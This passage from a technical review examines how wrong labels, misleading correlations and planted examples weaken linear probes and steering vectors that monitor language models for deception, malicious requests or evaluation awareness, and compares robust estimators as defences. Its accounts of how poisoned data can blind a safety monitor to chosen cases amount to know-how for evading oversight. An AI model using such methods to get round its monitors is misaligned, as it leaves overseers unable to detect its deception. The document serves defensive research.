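Training pairs from the second behaviour also change which harmless texts get high scores. Suppose the two behaviours are unrelated and their vectors are equally long. A clean probe gives no extra score to a text that shows only the second behaviour. If 30% of the training pairs come from that behaviour, such a text gets about 43% as much extra score as a genuine positive. If these texts are common in ordinary traffic, the builder has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, and the probe then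 misses more genuine positives.

In an extreme case, a misleading dataset can reverse a probe's ranking. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe trained on data in which truth always coincided with another label. The probe was perfect on similar test cases, but its AUROC was 0.080 on cases where the two labels disagreed.

Anderson and colleagues did not measure detection rates, and steering scores are not enough to calculate them. Even AUROC, which does measure classification, can be a poor guide to them. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. If the scores for positive and negative cases followed normal distributions of equal width, the probe would catch about 71% of positive cases at a 1% false alarm rate. It actually caught 18.9% at that rate and 56.8% at 2%. A clean probe this sensitive to the threshold could lose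 most of its detections or hardly any after a small rotation, depending on which harmless cases score highest.

Conversely, corruption could ruin steering but leave detection intact, because a steering vector works only if the model's later layers respond to it, whereas a probe's vector only has to correlate with the concept. The six behaviours also concern preferences that a model states when answering set questions, and these answers may have little in common with a lie in the middle of a long task. The steering results are good evidence of how bad data shifts a difference-of-means vector, but weak evidence of how many deceptive replies a monitor using that vector would miss.

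### Tests of wrong labels in probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the closest direct test. They trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. In one set of experiments, they randomly flipped 0% to 50% of the training labels, in eleven steps, and tested the probes on correct labels.

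The experiments tested whether sparse autoencoders make probes better. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of which are zero and which people can often interpret. On average, a probe that used only a few of these features was no better than ordinary logistic regression at any level of label noise, even though it might be expected to have less room to fit false labels.

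Kantamneni and colleagues normally chose whichever probe did best on validation data. Here the validation labels contained the same kind of errors as the training labels, so they compared two fixed methods instead. A builder who tunes a monitor on labels from the same faulty source as its training labels has this problem too, usually without knowing it.

This study covers many tasks and the full range of random errors, but it does not test safety monitors. It measures performance by AUROC, and its random flips leave out the systematic errors that are more likely to change a vector's direction.

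*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) includes an extreme case of wrong labels in its tests of a safety probe, which detects instructions planted in the screenshots an AI agent reads. As a sanity check, the researchers shuffled all the training labels, which removed any connection between label and content. With 107,520 inputs, the probe still separated the training data perfectly, but its AUROC on correctly labeled test cases was 0.492, about the same as guessing. A probe can therefore fit meaningless labels without any sign of trouble in training. The researchers didn't test what happens when only 5% or 20% of the labels are wrong.

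Hallucination detectors provide some evidence about systematic label errors. They flag claims in a model's answer that its source material contradicts or doesn't support. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that label errors that depended on the example significantly reduced detection, unlike random ones. This agrees with the geometry of concept vectors, where label swaps mostly cancel only if they are random. The evidence is indirect because a detector that reads text can respond to bad labels differently from a linear probe on activations.

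No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have added wrong labels in varying amounts to a deception or reward-hacking probe's training data and then measured the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. Such an experiment would not be difficult. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models at ten dataset sizes, and someone could repeat that design while varying the share of wrong labels. Random and systematic errors would need separate runs.

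Until someone does this, the best we can do is compare the corruption levels in the steering experiments with the error rates of real datasets. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong in its collection of 163,016 transcripts for training deception probes. If these errors were random, they would shorten a difference of means by about 1.5%, which no builder would notice. Other collections are much worse. In the part of Liars' Bench that Cooney and colleagues checked, about a third of the samples marked as lies were in doubt.

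The low estimate has its own weakness. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured errors against the judgement of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so any mistake it shares with the judges that filtered the data would not be counted. An average can also hide clusters of errors. A rate of 0.74% is about 1,200 wrong labels, and the collection combines 28 families of transcripts with at most 8,000 in each. If all the wrong labels were in one family, they would make up at least 15% of it.

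## Corruption that overall accuracy does not reveal

A low average error rate can hide a cluster of wrong labels, and a probe with a high average detection rate can still miss nearly every case of one kind. A probe can develop this weakness even when every label in the concept dataset is correct, if a feature such as a topic, a format or a set of words occurs much more often in one class than in the other. The fitting method doesn't separate such a feature from the concept, so it gives weight to both.

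### How a link becomes a sign of honesty

Take the shop's 300 replies again, and suppose that 135 of the 150 honest ones link to the terms and conditions but only 15 of the 150 deceptive ones do. Suppose also that deception and the link each shift an activation by 1 unit, in directions at right angles. The average deceptive reply then lies at $(1,\ 0.1)$ and the average honest reply at $(0,\ 0.9)$, so the difference of means is

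$$w = (1,\ -0.8).$$

The probe subtracts 0.8 from the score of any reply with a link. A deceptive reply with a link scores 0.2 on average, barely more than an honest reply without one.

The table uses the same noise as the earlier worked example (0.3 on each axis) and a threshold that 1% of honest replies exceed.

| Kind of reply | Number in the dataset | Average score | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
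| Honest, with link | 135 | −0.8 | under 0.1% |
| Honest, no link | 15 | 0 | 10% |
| Deceptive, no link | 135 | 1 | 90% |
| Deceptive, with link | 15 | 0.2 | 22% |

Overall, this probe catches 84% of deceptive replies and has an AUROC of 0.990. If links had been equally common in both classes, the probe would have ignored them and still caught 84%, with an AUROC of 0.991. These overall results are nearly the same on this data, but the probe misses 78% of deceptive replies with a link, when it would otherwise have missed 16%.

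In general, let $p_h$ and $p_d$ be the shares of honest and deceptive examples that carry the feature, and let $r$ be the length of the shift it causes. Measured from an honest reply without the feature, a deceptive reply with it has an average score of

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - (p_h - p_d)\,r^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the shift caused by deception alone. If the link shifted activations by 1.2 units instead of 1, deceptive replies with a link would score below honest replies without one.

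Logistic regression would use the link too, though only about half as strongly in this example, because deception already separates the classes well.

### Why a test set from the same source looks fine

A builder who holds back a fifth of these replies for testing gets about three deceptive replies that contain a link. If the probe misses two of them, that looks like bad luck. If one kind of case makes up a share $q$ of the deceptive test cases, missing all of them lowers the detection rate by at most $q$. If the source contains no such cases, data held out from it can't reveal the failure.

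The proportions may be quite different once the monitor is in use. If the shop starts putting a link in every reply, the detection rate falls from 84% to 22%. If it drops the links instead, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 10%.

### Misleading correlations without an attacker

Ordinary data collection often produces this pattern. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, which also differ in layout. Devbunova trained such a probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,076 prompts of each kind with matched lengths, then tested it on benchmark questions laid out like chat and chat laid out like benchmark questions.

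| Prompts | Called "evaluation" after the usual training | Called "evaluation" after training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting chat prompts in a formal academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect. The second probe did much better, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training data, so it may have learned to recognise the dataset that supplied the conversational test prompts.

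In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found similar faults in their own test material. Item numbers in some prompts correlated with the label, and the same requests appeared in both training and test data. In another test, reply length alone predicted the label on Llama-3.1-8B with an AUROC of 0.995.

Lie detectors have this problem too. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many of them treat obedience as honesty, since lying usually goes against what a model has been trained to do. To check, they gave Llama 3.3 70B simple tasks, such as adding 7 and 6, with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer came in round brackets and the false one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they mostly ranked the obedient falsehood as more honest than the disobedient truth. The exception failed badly on other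 tests. The probe with the largest training set, 129,776 responses, had the lowest score, 0.032.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on data that included questions with an instruction to answer falsely. They paired each question with both a true and a false answer and labelled the answers by truth alone. The probe's AUROC on the bracket test was 1.000, which is unsurprising because the data was designed to break the link between the instruction and the label. More impressively, it reached 0.976 on true and false answers that both followed a prompt to play a character with false beliefs. But other misleading features may remain unidentified. On Gemma 4, an older probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, yet its AUROC on the character test was 0.171.

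False alarms can have the same cause. *Position* (2026) describes tests in which Apollo Research's deception probes often flagged text that only looks deceptive, such as sarcasm, an actor rehearsing a deceptive line, or a translation of such a line.

### Probes for malicious requests

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of such failures. It tested probes that detect malicious requests from the last token's activation, using seven Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources. But they caught only 0% to 43% of the malicious prompts in two unfamiliar collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and probes on larger models did no better. The probes still recognised 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts, so the main failure was missed attacks.

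Wang and colleagues then examined what the classifiers had learned. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original data, so the wording alone was almost enough to predict the label. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still called 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

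When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of the language models themselves answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time.

*The Illusion of Intent*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports an even sharper drop for linear probes that detect malicious intent in several language models. Removing the words that best predict the label lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. This near-complete reversal is too large to be explained by requests becoming harmless without their dangerous words, since that could lower AUROC only to about 0.5. A second test, which avoids this ambiguity by comparing harmless and malicious prompts with the same vocabulary, exposed further weaknesses. In a small pilot study, training on such pairs made the probes considerably more reliable.

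Li and colleagues also found evidence that probes can detect more than word frequencies. After fixing the numbering and keeping repeated requests out of the test data, they trained new probes that recognised harmful requests from an outside source with AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies. Another probe, which used only the prompt, predicted whether Llama would answer unsafely. Its AUROC was 0.973 even when all the requests were harmful, so it couldn't rely on the difference between harmful and harmless topics.

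Part of the disagreement may come from the metric. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a new dataset can shift every score without changing the ranking. A probe may therefore rank unfamiliar prompts fairly well while its old threshold misses nearly all the malicious ones. This is still a serious failure for a monitor. Choosing a new threshold could fix it, but can't fix the reversed rankings in *The Illusion of Intent*.

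### CARE: separating the concept from its context

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, proposed a fitting method for data with such correlations. CARE stands for Context-Aided Representation Extraction. The builder gives each example a second label for its context $z$, such as the style of the prompt. CARE then fits one shared vector $w_0$ and an additional vector $u_z$ for each context. It keeps only the part of $u_z$ at right angles to $w_0$ and scales both vectors to length 1. The score of an activation $x$ from context $z$ is

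$$s_z(x) = w_0\cdot x + u_z\cdot x + b.$$

The method fits both vectors together by minimising the logistic loss averaged over the contexts. An optional term trains each $u_z$ to predict the label by itself, and another penalises differences in how well $w_0$ works across contexts. $w_0$ is meant to capture what the contexts have in common, while each $u_z$ captures what is specific to one. The builder can then use $w_0$ alone, which requires no context labels for new cases, or add $u_z$ if the context is known.

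Karlekar and colleagues tested this on three concepts and four small models. For harmful requests, they used 500 training prompts, in which 95% of the harmful prompts used role-play or another disguise and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. For grammatical number, they used 600 sentence beginnings, in which 95% of singular subjects came in simple phrases and 95% of plural subjects came in complex ones. The test data followed the same pattern, had no pattern, or reversed it. The table gives accuracy for some of the models, first with the same pattern and then with the pattern reversed.

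| Task and model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | CARE, shared vector only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number, GPT-2 (layer 10) | 93.3% → 6.0% | 93.2% → 19.2% | 99.4% → 84.5% |
| Grammatical number, Gemma-2B | 93.3% → 6.0% | 92.5% → 9.2% | 94.3% → 68.5% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B | 94.7% → 44.0% | 94.5% → 46.5% | 91.0% → 81.5% |
| Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B (layer 15) | 94.0% → 22.7% | 94.1% → 37.2% | 93.6% → 51.5% |

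A classifier that used only the type of phrase would be right 95% of the time on the original pattern and 5% of the time on the reversed one. On the grammar task, the difference of means scored so close to these figures that it must have learned almost nothing but phrase type. Yet on GPT-2, with the pattern reversed, it steered the model's choice of verb more effectively than any other method while classifying only 6% of examples correctly. A successful steering test is therefore no evidence that the same vector will work in a monitor.

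CARE had the best accuracy by a statistically significant margin in 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data, counting whichever of its two versions did better. But on Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy on reversed data was close to chance. Adding the context's own vector sometimes brought the fault back, as with harmful requests on Gemma-2B, where it cut accuracy on reversed data from 81.5% to 43.4%.

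The researchers also tested the harmful-request probes on 400 prompts from a different dataset, WildGuard. On Gemma-2B, CARE's shared vector was 79.7% accurate, compared with 65.2% for the difference of means and 65.7% for logistic regression. On Qwen2.5-7B, CARE beat logistic regression by only 3 to 5 percentage points. None of these tests measured detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

CARE depends on a second set of labels, the context labels, which can also be wrong. Karlekar and colleagues tested this on the grammar task by randomly flipping 2% to 50% of the context labels and left the concept labels correct. On reversed data, the shared vector's accuracy on Ministral-3B was 77.6% with clean context labels and between 72.4% and 77.4% with corrupted ones. On GPT-2, it rose from 83.5% with clean context labels to 88.0% with half of them flipped.

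CARE still did far better than ordinary logistic regression when half the context labels were flipped at random, which left them with no information about the context. Much of its advantage on this task must therefore come from something other than those labels, perhaps the way it splits each score between two vectors of fixed length. The experiment did not test mistakes that follow a pattern, or wrong concept labels. A builder has to think of a context before labelling it, so CARE offers no clear protection against a misleading feature that nobody has noticed.

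### Does a linear probe's simplicity protect it?

An attacker may want a monitor to fail on one kind of case and work normally otherwise. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) found that corrupting 1% of the data used to retrain a safety classifier on user-submitted attacks produced error rates of up to 100% on chosen kinds of harmless input and up to 96% on harmful input. The classifier was a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter language model, not a linear probe.

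A linear probe is probably harder to manipulate this precisely than a fine-tuned network. Its score is a sum, so if features add up in the activations, each one raises or lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the text contains. The shop's probe can't treat a link as a sign of honesty only in replies about refunds, unless the language model already represents that combination as a feature. A fine-tuned network can learn such exceptions during fine-tuning.

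A difference of means also dilutes rare features. Suppose only 3 of the 150 honest replies have some feature and no deceptive reply does. If the feature shifts activations by a distance $r$, it lowers the score of a reply that has it by $0.02\,r^2$. It would have to shift activations about seven times as far as deception does to cancel deception's effect on the score.

Logistic regression offers less protection of this kind, because on a small dataset it can fit a few unusual examples separately. But it can ignore a misleading feature if the concept is clear enough. In one of the simulations by Karlekar and colleagues, where a single direction determined the label and the context was misleading, logistic regression was 99.7% accurate on reversed data, compared with 83.5% for the difference of means.

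Using a simpler classifier doesn't help when the misleading feature is itself simple. Wang and colleagues compared three classifiers on Gemma-3-4b activations: a support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between the classes), logistic regression and a small neural network with 100 hidden units. All three were 99% accurate on familiar data but only about 23% to 30% accurate on the harmless prompts that kept the structure of malicious ones. Devbunova largely corrected a probe by changing only its training data, so the data seems to matter more than the type of classifier.

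A probe that uses a single direction can miss one kind of deception. If two kinds look different in the activations, one vector has to fit both, and the kind with fewer training examples influences it less. In another simulation by Karlekar and colleagues, the concept pointed in conflicting directions in two contexts. Logistic regression was right only 54.1% of the time on reversed data, while versions of CARE that were given the context reached 92% to 96%. This fits the finding by Natarajan and colleagues that probes work better when they target a specific kind of deception.

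A linear probe's limited capacity therefore probably makes it hard to plant a failure that depends on a rare combination of features, especially in a difference-of-means probe. It protects much less against a failure that depends on a common feature that the language model represents strongly, such as the format of a prompt. It is unknown how many examples it would take to plant either kind of failure in a deception probe, because none of these studies varied that number.

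## Estimators that resist bad examples

A builder who suspects that a concept dataset contains bad examples, but can't tell which ones, can change how the probe is computed. For a difference-of-means probe, the builder only has to replace the two class means with robust estimates, whose error stays limited when some examples are arbitrarily bad. Logistic regression needs a different loss or a rule for discarding examples during fitting. Most of these methods work well when each example has a handful of measurements, but much less well on a few hundred activations with thousands of entries each.

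### Medians, blocks and trimming

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each activation entry separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples. Every example pulls on it with the same force however far away it is, so outliers gain no influence from distance. According to *On the breakdown point of transport-based quantiles* (2024), both medians have a breakdown point of one half and are quick to compute. Neither requires the builder to know how many examples are bad.

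Median of means splits a class's examples into blocks, averages each block and takes the coordinate-wise median of the averages. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) compares this to a "majority vote" among independent estimates. The method fails once half the blocks contain a bad example. With 100 examples in ten blocks, five bad examples in different blocks are enough, so the breakdown point is 5%.

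The Lee–Valiant estimator, from *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (Lee and Valiant, 2022), trims examples by distance. It first uses median of means on part of the data to find a provisional centre. It then finds the $t$ examples farthest from that centre and averages the examples' offsets from it, counting the offsets of those $t$ examples as zero. Anderson and colleagues describe a softer version, in which examples outside a central region count for less the farther out they are. Both versions need a sound provisional centre, and the trimming version also needs $t$ to be at least the number of distant bad examples.

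Lee and Valiant's proof assumes independent examples from a single distribution, so it doesn't cover planted examples. It also requires about 28 billion examples even at its loosest settings, although Lee and Valiant didn't try to reduce the constants. Only experiments can therefore justify using the estimator on a concept dataset.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, bad examples around $(0, 3)$ replaced some of 100 positives with a mean of $(1, 0)$. With ten replacements, taking the median of each coordinate tilts the vector by 2.5°, compared with 18° for the ordinary mean. The ten bad examples fall below the median of the first coordinate, so only 44% of the genuine positives do, which puts the median at 0.96. The same reasoning gives 0.04 for the second coordinate.

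The table also shows a simplified Lee–Valiant estimator, which discards the ten examples farthest from the coordinate-wise median and averages the rest.

| Estimate of the positive mean | Tilt, 10 bad | Detection rate at 1% false alarms, 10 bad | Tilt, 20 bad | Detection rate at 1% false alarms, 20 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 18° | 80% | 37° | 63% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.5° | 84% | 6° | 84% |
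| Mean without the 10 farthest | 0° | 84% | 21° | 79% |

Trimming works well unless there are more bad examples than the builder expected. Discarding 20 examples would have removed all the bad ones in both cases, along with a few good ones. Median of means with ten blocks would hardly help, because ten bad examples scattered at random would land in about two thirds of the blocks.

### Why distance stops helping in high dimensions

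Now suppose that each activation has 4,096 entries, with independent noise of 0.3 on each. An ordinary example then lies about $0.3 \times \sqrt{4096} = 19.2$ from its class mean, and nearly all of them lie between 18.6 and 19.8. The bad examples have an extra offset of 3.2, but it is at right angles to most of the noise, so their typical distance is

$$\sqrt{19.2^2 + 3.2^2} \approx 19.5 .$$

Discarding the ten farthest examples would now remove about six good examples and four of the ten bad ones. The remaining bad examples would still tilt the vector by 12°, on top of any tilt from chance variation.

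Bad examples can do much more harm without looking unusual. If all ten lie at a single point 19.2 from the positive mean, they are at a typical distance from it. But their offsets all point the same way and add up, while those of genuine examples mostly cancel. The ordinary mean therefore moves by 1.9, almost twice the distance between the classes. If the offset is at right angles to the true direction, this turns the vector by 62°.

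Both medians do even worse here. The geometric median moves by 2.1. The coordinate-wise median moves by 2.7 if the offset is spread evenly over the coordinates, because errors of only 0.04 add up over 4,096 coordinates. Both methods have a breakdown point of one half, but this guarantees only that the error stays finite. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) explains that their error can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

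### Filtering by direction

Bad examples that are all shifted in the same direction add variance along it, even if none is unusually far from the centre. Spectral filtering checks for this extra variance. The algorithm in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) finds the direction in which the data vary most and compares the variance there with what clean data should show. If the variance is too large, the algorithm discards the examples that lie too far out along that direction and repeats the process. When the clean data have a known covariance and few extreme values, the error is at most proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, however many dimensions there are.

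Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala published a related method in 2016. It first gives less weight to examples far from the coordinate-wise median. It then averages the data in the half of the dimensions with the least variance, where bad examples can't have shifted the mean much. It repeats these steps on the other half until only one or two dimensions remain, where it takes a median.

*Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector* (Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan, 2022) lists no breakdown point for either method. It combines ideas from both into an estimator with a breakdown point of one half. This estimator doesn't require the share of bad examples as an input, but it still requires an approximate covariance for the clean data.

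The guarantee for filtering requires roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For 4,096 dimensions and 10% corruption, that is about 410,000, before constants and logarithms. The reason is that a filter has to tell suspicious variance from chance variance, and chance variance is large when examples are scarce. With $n$ clean examples, the largest variance in any direction appears to be about

$$\Big(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\Big)^2$$

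times its true value. For 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, this factor is 55. The ten bad examples around $(0, 3)$ increase the true variance in their direction only 11-fold, so a filter could easily miss them. The ten at a single point would increase it about 370-fold and stand out clearly. Filtering can therefore stop the most damaging clusters even on small datasets, but moderate ones can hide in the noise.

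Robust estimation may be easier on real activations, because their variance is usually concentrated in some directions. Some of the error bounds that Bateni and colleagues compare depend on the effective rank (the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction) rather than the number of dimensions. But filtering depends on the covariance, which a builder can't estimate well from a few hundred examples.

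### Tests with few examples

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) tested these methods on data with about as many dimensions as examples, or more. The first tests used artificial data with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 1 in each dimension), 10% of which was corrupted. The table shows the distance between the estimated and true means in 500 dimensions. Quantum entropy scoring is a refinement of filtering that scores each example along many directions at once. The last row is calculated from the number of clean examples.

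| Method | Error with 500 examples | Error with 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| Filtering, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filtering, adjusted threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, adjusted threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Mean of the clean examples only | about 1.05 | about 1.67 |

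The original threshold doesn't account for chance variance, so even clean data fail the test and the filter keeps discarding examples until hardly any remain. Anderson and Phillips added the $\sqrt{d/n}$ term, which almost eliminated the damage. A builder who uses a standard filter without this correction could get a much worse probe than the ordinary mean would give.

In a similar test, the bad examples formed a cluster at the same distance from the mean as ordinary ones. The simplified Lee–Valiant estimator and both medians did far worse than the adjusted filters, and seemed to do worse than the ordinary mean at high levels of corruption.

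The ranking changed on real data. Anderson and Phillips took last-layer activations (embeddings) of the word "field" from four small language models with 384 to 768 dimensions. The genuine sentences were about fields of land, and the corrupted data included sentences about fields of study. With 400 sentences, quantum entropy scoring came very close to the clean mean on all four models, and the Lee–Valiant estimator did so on three. Filtering failed badly even with the adjusted threshold, apparently because the covariance was unknown and the data weren't bell-shaped. Quantum entropy scoring also needed a rule that stopped it after it discarded twice the expected share of bad examples.

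These tests favour the defender in two ways. Anderson and Phillips gave the methods the true share of bad examples, although the best ones also worked with an overestimate. Two meanings of a word are also probably easier to separate than honest and deceptive replies on the same subject.

### Results on steering vectors

Anderson and colleagues then tried robust estimators of the mean on their corrupted steering data, and the Lee–Valiant estimator gave the best results. With random text in up to 30% of the pairs, its steering was indistinguishable from steering with clean data. With swapped labels, it came close to clean steering except at 40% corruption. It also removed most of the damage from opposed behaviours and had almost no effect on clean data.

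The other methods (median of means, quantum entropy scoring and coordinate-wise pruning) mostly gave about the same result as the ordinary mean of the corrupted data. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers, which the researchers attribute to activations that don't follow a bell curve and to having more dimensions than examples. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because even the Lee–Valiant estimator gave only partial protection with 8,068 training pairs. Computing a robust mean of the differences within pairs, instead of one for each class, usually weakened the protection.

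Quantum entropy scoring was the best method on word embeddings but nearly useless on steering data. Median of means also went from good to poor, possibly because of how the bad examples fell into blocks. Bad examples grouped at the end of an unshuffled dataset spoil only one or two blocks, so median of means works well, but if they are scattered, as a careful attacker would arrange, they reach most blocks. Tests on one kind of data are a poor basis for choosing a robust estimator for another.

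The steering results also overstate how much a monitor would gain from the Lee–Valiant estimator. When labels were swapped, the estimator restored much of the vector's length but hardly changed its angle. A probe trained on 800 pairs can mostly make up for lost length with a new threshold.

### When the estimator keeps the wrong examples

The Lee–Valiant estimator was less reliable when the planted behaviour resembled the intended one. It still usually reduced the unwanted behaviour, but when power-seeking examples replaced some of the wealth-seeking pairs, the estimator's vector pointed more towards power-seeking than the corrupted vector computed without it. Anderson and colleagues found that the estimator had treated the genuine activations as the outliers.

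This can happen because the method uses only each example's distance from the centre. If two behaviours are similar, their means are close and the centre lies near both, so an example's distance depends mostly on how spread out its own group is. Suppose 70 genuine examples have noise of 0.3 on each of 4,096 axes, and 30 planted ones have slightly less noise, 0.29. If the two means are 1 unit apart, the genuine examples lie about 19.2 from the centre and the planted ones about 18.6.

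In that case, discarding the 30 farthest examples removes only genuine ones, leaving 40 genuine and 30 planted, so the planted share rises from 30% to 43%. The clean vectors for wealth-seeking and power-seeking have a cosine of 0.77. If they are equally long and both classes are poisoned and trimmed in the same way, the planted examples turn the vector by 17° after trimming, compared with 12° without it. This could happen without anyone intending it if the planted examples are more uniform than the genuine ones, for example because they come from a single template.

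A robust estimator can also make a probe rely more on a misleading correlation in correctly labelled data. In the shop's dataset, 90% of honest replies contain a link and 90% of deceptive replies don't. The few exceptions are the only evidence that links and honesty are different things, and a median gives them less influence than a mean does. Replacing both means with coordinate-wise medians changes the vector from $(1, -0.8)$ to $(1, -0.92)$. The probe then catches only 14% of the deceptive replies that contain a link, down from 22%.

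### Robust ways to fit a classifier

In logistic regression, the loss on a falsely labeled example grows without limit as the fit gets worse, although the example's influence on the weights levels off. A bounded loss has a maximum, and the simplest one is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Lecué and Lerasle (2017) show in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* that with this loss, $m$ bad examples among $n$ can change the average loss of any classifier by at most $2m/n$. For 3 bad examples in 300, that is two percentage points. However, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general.

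A smooth alternative is to use the probability that the probe gives to the opposite of the example's label as the loss. For an example with a score of 5 on the wrong side, the pull on the fit is 99% of the maximum under logistic loss, but less than 1% of that maximum under this loss. If the example is a rare but genuine kind of lie, the probe learns almost nothing from it.

Trimmed losses go further and ignore the worst-fitting examples. An early version for ordinary regression, least trimmed squares, minimises the sum of the smaller half of the squared errors. Lecué and Lerasle instead randomly divide the examples into blocks at each training step, calculate each block's average loss, and update the model using the block with the median loss. Examples that rarely end up in the median block are likely outliers.

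All of these methods identify bad examples by how poorly the probe fits them, so on a small concept dataset they need a strong penalty or early stopping to keep the probe from fitting the false labels too.

If the builder knows how often labels are wrong, the loss can take this into account. Giorgio Patrini and colleagues proposed corrections of this kind for neural networks in 2017. Suppose annotators mark a deceptive reply as honest with probability $a$ and an honest one as deceptive with probability $b$. If the probe gives a reply a probability $p$ of being deceptive, the probability that its recorded label is "deceptive" is

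$$(1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

The builder fits the probe so that this quantity, rather than $p$, matches the recorded labels. The correction also bounds the loss on each example, at $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ when $a = b = 0.1$.

But one pair of error rates can't describe mistakes that depend on what a reply says. If someone relabels all twelve replies that hide a cancellation fee as honest, the average error rate among the 150 deceptive replies is 8%, but the rate for hidden fees is 100%. Correcting for an 8% error rate across all deceptive replies wouldn't train the probe to classify hiding a fee as deceptive.

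Experiments on fine-tuned text classifiers suggest that robust fitting helps most when errors have a pattern. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) compares several methods on TREC, a dataset of questions labelled by type. With 40% of labels changed at random, ordinary training reached 92.3% accuracy and training with a robust loss reached 94.9%. When 40% of labels were wrong but the errors favoured particular labels, ordinary training fell to 72.8% and the robust loss to 82.6%. Co-teaching, in which two networks select well-fitting examples for each other, reached 91.6%. Training these classifiers updates a whole language model, so the figures may not carry over to linear probes.

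Sever (2019) applies spectral filtering to a classifier's gradients. The gradient of an example's loss determines how training on that example changes the weights. Sever fits the classifier, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, discards examples with extreme gradients along it and fits again. It can catch a group of examples that push the weights in the same direction, even if their activations look normal. Like spectral filtering, Sever needs many examples to work reliably. It can also miss a mislabeled example that the probe has already fitted, because that example produces almost no gradient.

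### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a long list of features, can also help clean up a concept vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep only the features whose average values differ most between the positive and negative examples. They set the others to zero, reconstruct the activations and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Then they compute a difference of means or fit a linear probe as usual.

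They tested the vectors on six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts per behaviour, keeping 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 of the 131,072 features. The score is the increase in the share of answers that show the desired behaviour. Averaged over the six behaviours, ordinary difference-of-means vectors scored 19.7%, and the denoised ones scored between 19.0% and 23.3%, depending on the number of features. Vectors from linear probes scored 17.3% without denoising and between 12.3% and 16.3% with it. The researchers report that denoising improved the linear-probe vectors on four behaviours, but only when they chose the best number of features for each behaviour. With 50 prompts, one answer changes a behaviour's score by two points.

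The method wasn't designed to resist an attacker. It removes features that differ little between the classes, but a successful attack creates a feature that differs a lot. In the shop's dataset, a feature for links would be among the first it kept. The researchers tested the method against noise by amplifying the features it would normally discard, and did not plant any examples.

Sparse features also show little sign of protecting a detector. Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage for them under random label errors. In their tests on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, probes built on sparse features often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression.

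The table summarises the methods. In the last column, "none known" means no published test on deliberately corrupted training data for a safety probe.

| Method | Corruption it resists | Data it needs | Evidence on language-model activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise and geometric medians | Distant examples, in few dimensions | No fixed minimum, but error can grow with $\sqrt d$ | Coordinate-wise median worse than the mean on clean embeddings from three of four models |
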